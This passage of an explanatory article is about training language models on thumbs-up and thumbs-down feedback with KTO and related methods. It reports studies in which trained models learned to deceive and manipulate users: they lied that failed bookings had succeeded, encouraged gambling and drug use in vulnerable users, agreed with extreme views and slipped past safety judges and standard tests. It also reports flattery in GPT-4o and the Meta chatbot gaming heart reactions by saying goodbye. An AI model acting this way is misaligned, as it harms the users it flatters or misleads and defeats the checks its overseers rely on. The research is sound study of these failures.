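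They also describe the result as an advantage in handling intransitive feedback, but a disagreement between two groups about $a$ and $b$ is not intransitive. In the earlier example of a circular preference, three responses each beat the next 70% of the time. Splitting those pairs into separate labels gives every response as many desirable labels as undesirable ones, so its average loss is 0.5 whatever the policy does. KTO therefore ignores such data, but DPO isn't misled by it either.

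Both versions of the theorem assume that the labels come from comparisons. With separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, approval of $a$ doesn't count against $b$. If 55% of users approve of $a$ and 95% approve of $b$, KTO pushes both responses up, and pushes $b$ harder. A response then has a "majority" if its weighted approval exceeds its weighted disapproval. If thumbs-up clicks have ten times the weight of thumbs-down clicks, 10% approval is enough for a majority.

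### What the minority gets

Suppose 60% of users want recipes in grams and 40% want cups, and the reference policy uses each unit half the time. DPO's optimal policy would use grams 60% of the time at β = 1, matching the share of users who want them, and 98% of the time at the usual β of 0.1. KTO moves towards always using grams, and would do so with any majority, even 51%.

Matching the users' proportions works poorly for a single answer, even if it may seem fairer. If the model picks grams at random 60% of the time, only 52% of users get the unit they wanted, compared with 60% if it always picks grams. Random picking gives the wrong unit to 60% of the minority and 40% of the majority. It would be better to ask the user, or to infer the answer from the conversation.

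This is a small annoyance for recipes, but it matters more when the groups disagree about religion, politics or how frankly to discuss an illness. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, including that of John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the worst-off. They also warn that the people who supply the labels may not represent the population, so the view favoured by most labellers may not be the view of most people. Since people's preferences are partly shaped by the models they use, a widely used KTO model might also make those preferences more alike.

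Developers could collect single labels from groups that paid annotation usually misses, and train separate models for different users. KTO doesn't tailor answers to users by itself, because its loss doesn't depend on who gave each label. If the prompt includes facts about the user, however, the policy can learn to give different people different answers. This resolves the conflict between users who want measurements in grams and those who want cups, but it also lets the policy learn which users will reward bad behaviour.

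### Learning to manipulate users who approve

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to study this danger. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained chat model, in repeated rounds. In each round, the current policy talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up clicks and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down clicks. One pass of KTO over these examples, with β = 0.1, produced the policy for the next round. Unlike ordinary offline KTO, each round therefore trained on fresh responses.

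The simulated users gave feedback that a model could exploit in four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk about problems such as gambling or drug use | Support for what they wanted to do | To encourage the harmful behaviour |
| Help with a booking, where the booking tool always failed | Not hearing about the error | To lie that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
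| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | Replies that followed a harmful choice, which the simulation made pleasant | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Questions about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model initially behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, except for some in which users asked for advice. It learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction considered taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

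Real users would not all reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the others appropriately. Feedback from the sensible majority didn't prevent this, because the prompt described each user's character and nearly all the feedback from vulnerable users favoured encouragement.

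Selecting extreme ratings may also have helped. The desirable examples came from the top 6.25% of conversations, so if the vulnerable 2% gave the highest ratings, they could have supplied almost a third of these examples. Something similar could happen in a real product if only users with strong feelings give feedback.

The model learned to target vulnerable users even without an obvious clue to who they were. In one version, vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the prompt described users as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. In another version, the two groups started with identical descriptions, so the model could tell them apart only from the conversation. Half of the users were vulnerable, and the model behaved harmfully in 75% of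 its conversations with them and in 20% of its conversations with the others. It therefore sometimes mistook other users for vulnerable ones and harmed people who didn't reward the behaviour.

### Why the safeguards didn't work well

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by adding safety data to every round of training. They took two public datasets of safety comparisons and split each pair into a desirable and an undesirable response. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when the added data made up 75% of the training examples. It did improve the models' scores on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. The effect on harmful behaviour was probably weak because the safety data and the simulated conversations contain different prompts, so the model could learn to be careful with the safety prompts and flattering in the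 conversations.

They also used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a simple question about harm, a longer list of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cutoff, and a version that relabelled vetoed responses as undesirable instead of discarding them. These filters often helped, but none was reliably best.

In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline ones. In the booking task, the filter could stop the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The judge missed much of this, although its instructions described hiding errors from the user as deception.

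Standard tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity missed most of the change too. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. We should expect this from a model that misbehaves only with certain people, since the test questions don't describe such people. Developers would be more likely to notice the change if they tested the model on conversations like those used in training.

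The problem isn't specific to KTO. Williams and colleagues got similar results in early experiments with supervised fine-tuning on only the best-rated conversations, although training was slower and less reliable. They regard KTO as a stand-in for stronger methods. The behaviour also appeared in Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often it would in practice. All the users were simulated, real booking tools don't always fail, and harmful choices don't reliably lead to pleasant experiences. Real feedback is also much sparser than a rating for every reply, which would slow the learning. Still, the main result requires only that a small share of users reward harmful replies and that something in the conversation identifies them.

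### Thumbs-up clicks and sycophancy in ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

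This was reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including the clicks, not KTO. OpenAI believes the clicks and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so the incident doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks. OpenAI says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift.

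How the update passed its checks matters just as much for anyone using KTO. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive signals. A trial that measures thumbs-up clicks can't show that those clicks are misleading. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

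OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the incident, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with answers that users come to regret. But long-term satisfaction is harder to trace to a single response, so it is harder to use as a label. A user may also stay satisfied with a flattering model for a long time.

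### Heart reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a company, in this case Meta, deliberately gives user approval more weight. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could add a heart reaction to a response. The researchers first trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get a heart, counting every response without one as negative. Since only about 0.1% of responses got a heart, nearly all good answers had a negative label. The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The feedback was binary and came from real users, though this wasn't KTO either.

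They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, varied the weight on hearts, and tested each resulting model on at least a million prompts from live users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The reactions increased, so the reward model had learned something true about users. The larger gain was from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 prompts. The helpfulness score, which comes from a reward model trained on comparisons by experts rather than users, fell as the weight on hearts rose. The safety score also fell for both models.

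A model can learn to exploit approval without flattering anyone. Users often left a heart as they ended a pleasant conversation, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one in the training data. The model with the highest weight on hearts began saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished, in some cases after every message. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A KTO dataset built from the same hearts would contain the same correlation, so training on it would presumably favour goodbyes too.

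The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely respond well to being refused. Han and colleagues tried to filter such examples out of the training data, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. Standard KTO has no second reward, but a developer can add safety examples to the dataset or change their weights. Experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that this may not be enough.

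However, new users who left more hearts were more likely to still be active in their second week. The same was true of thumbs-up clicks, though the correlation was a little weaker. These are only correlations, and people may keep using a product for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its answers. Han and colleagues conclude that their reward model, used alone, would give too much weight to a positive tone.

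### Learning from what users write next

A user's next message often contains more information than a click. "You ignored the word limit", for example, identifies the mistake. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on these messages without converting them into labels. They show the model the original prompt together with the user's later message $o$, and measure how this changes the probability of each token in the response:

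$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,o,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

The update makes a token more likely if this log-ratio is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. Given the complaint, the model still assigns a high probability to "YES" but a lower one to the rest than it did before, so training makes only the unwanted words less likely. KTO would lower the probability of the whole response, including the correct "YES".

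Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on about 14,000 real conversations with older OpenAI models. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 rose for all four, by 8.2 points for Qwen3-4B and by 0.9 to 2.6 points for the others. Qwen3-4B's score on hard maths and coding prompts fell slightly, from 9.0 to 7.8. These are useful gains from data that most companies already have, but the study doesn't compare the method with KTO on clicks from the same conversations.

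Accidental clicks should affect this method less, because the model can use the user's message to judge whether they were complaining. The model can still learn to please users against their interests. If a user writes "I was hoping you'd agree with me", the model will probably assign agreement a higher probability given that message, and training will reinforce it. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the method increases the reward of the user who is writing. If that user wants flattery, the reward is highest when the model flatters them.
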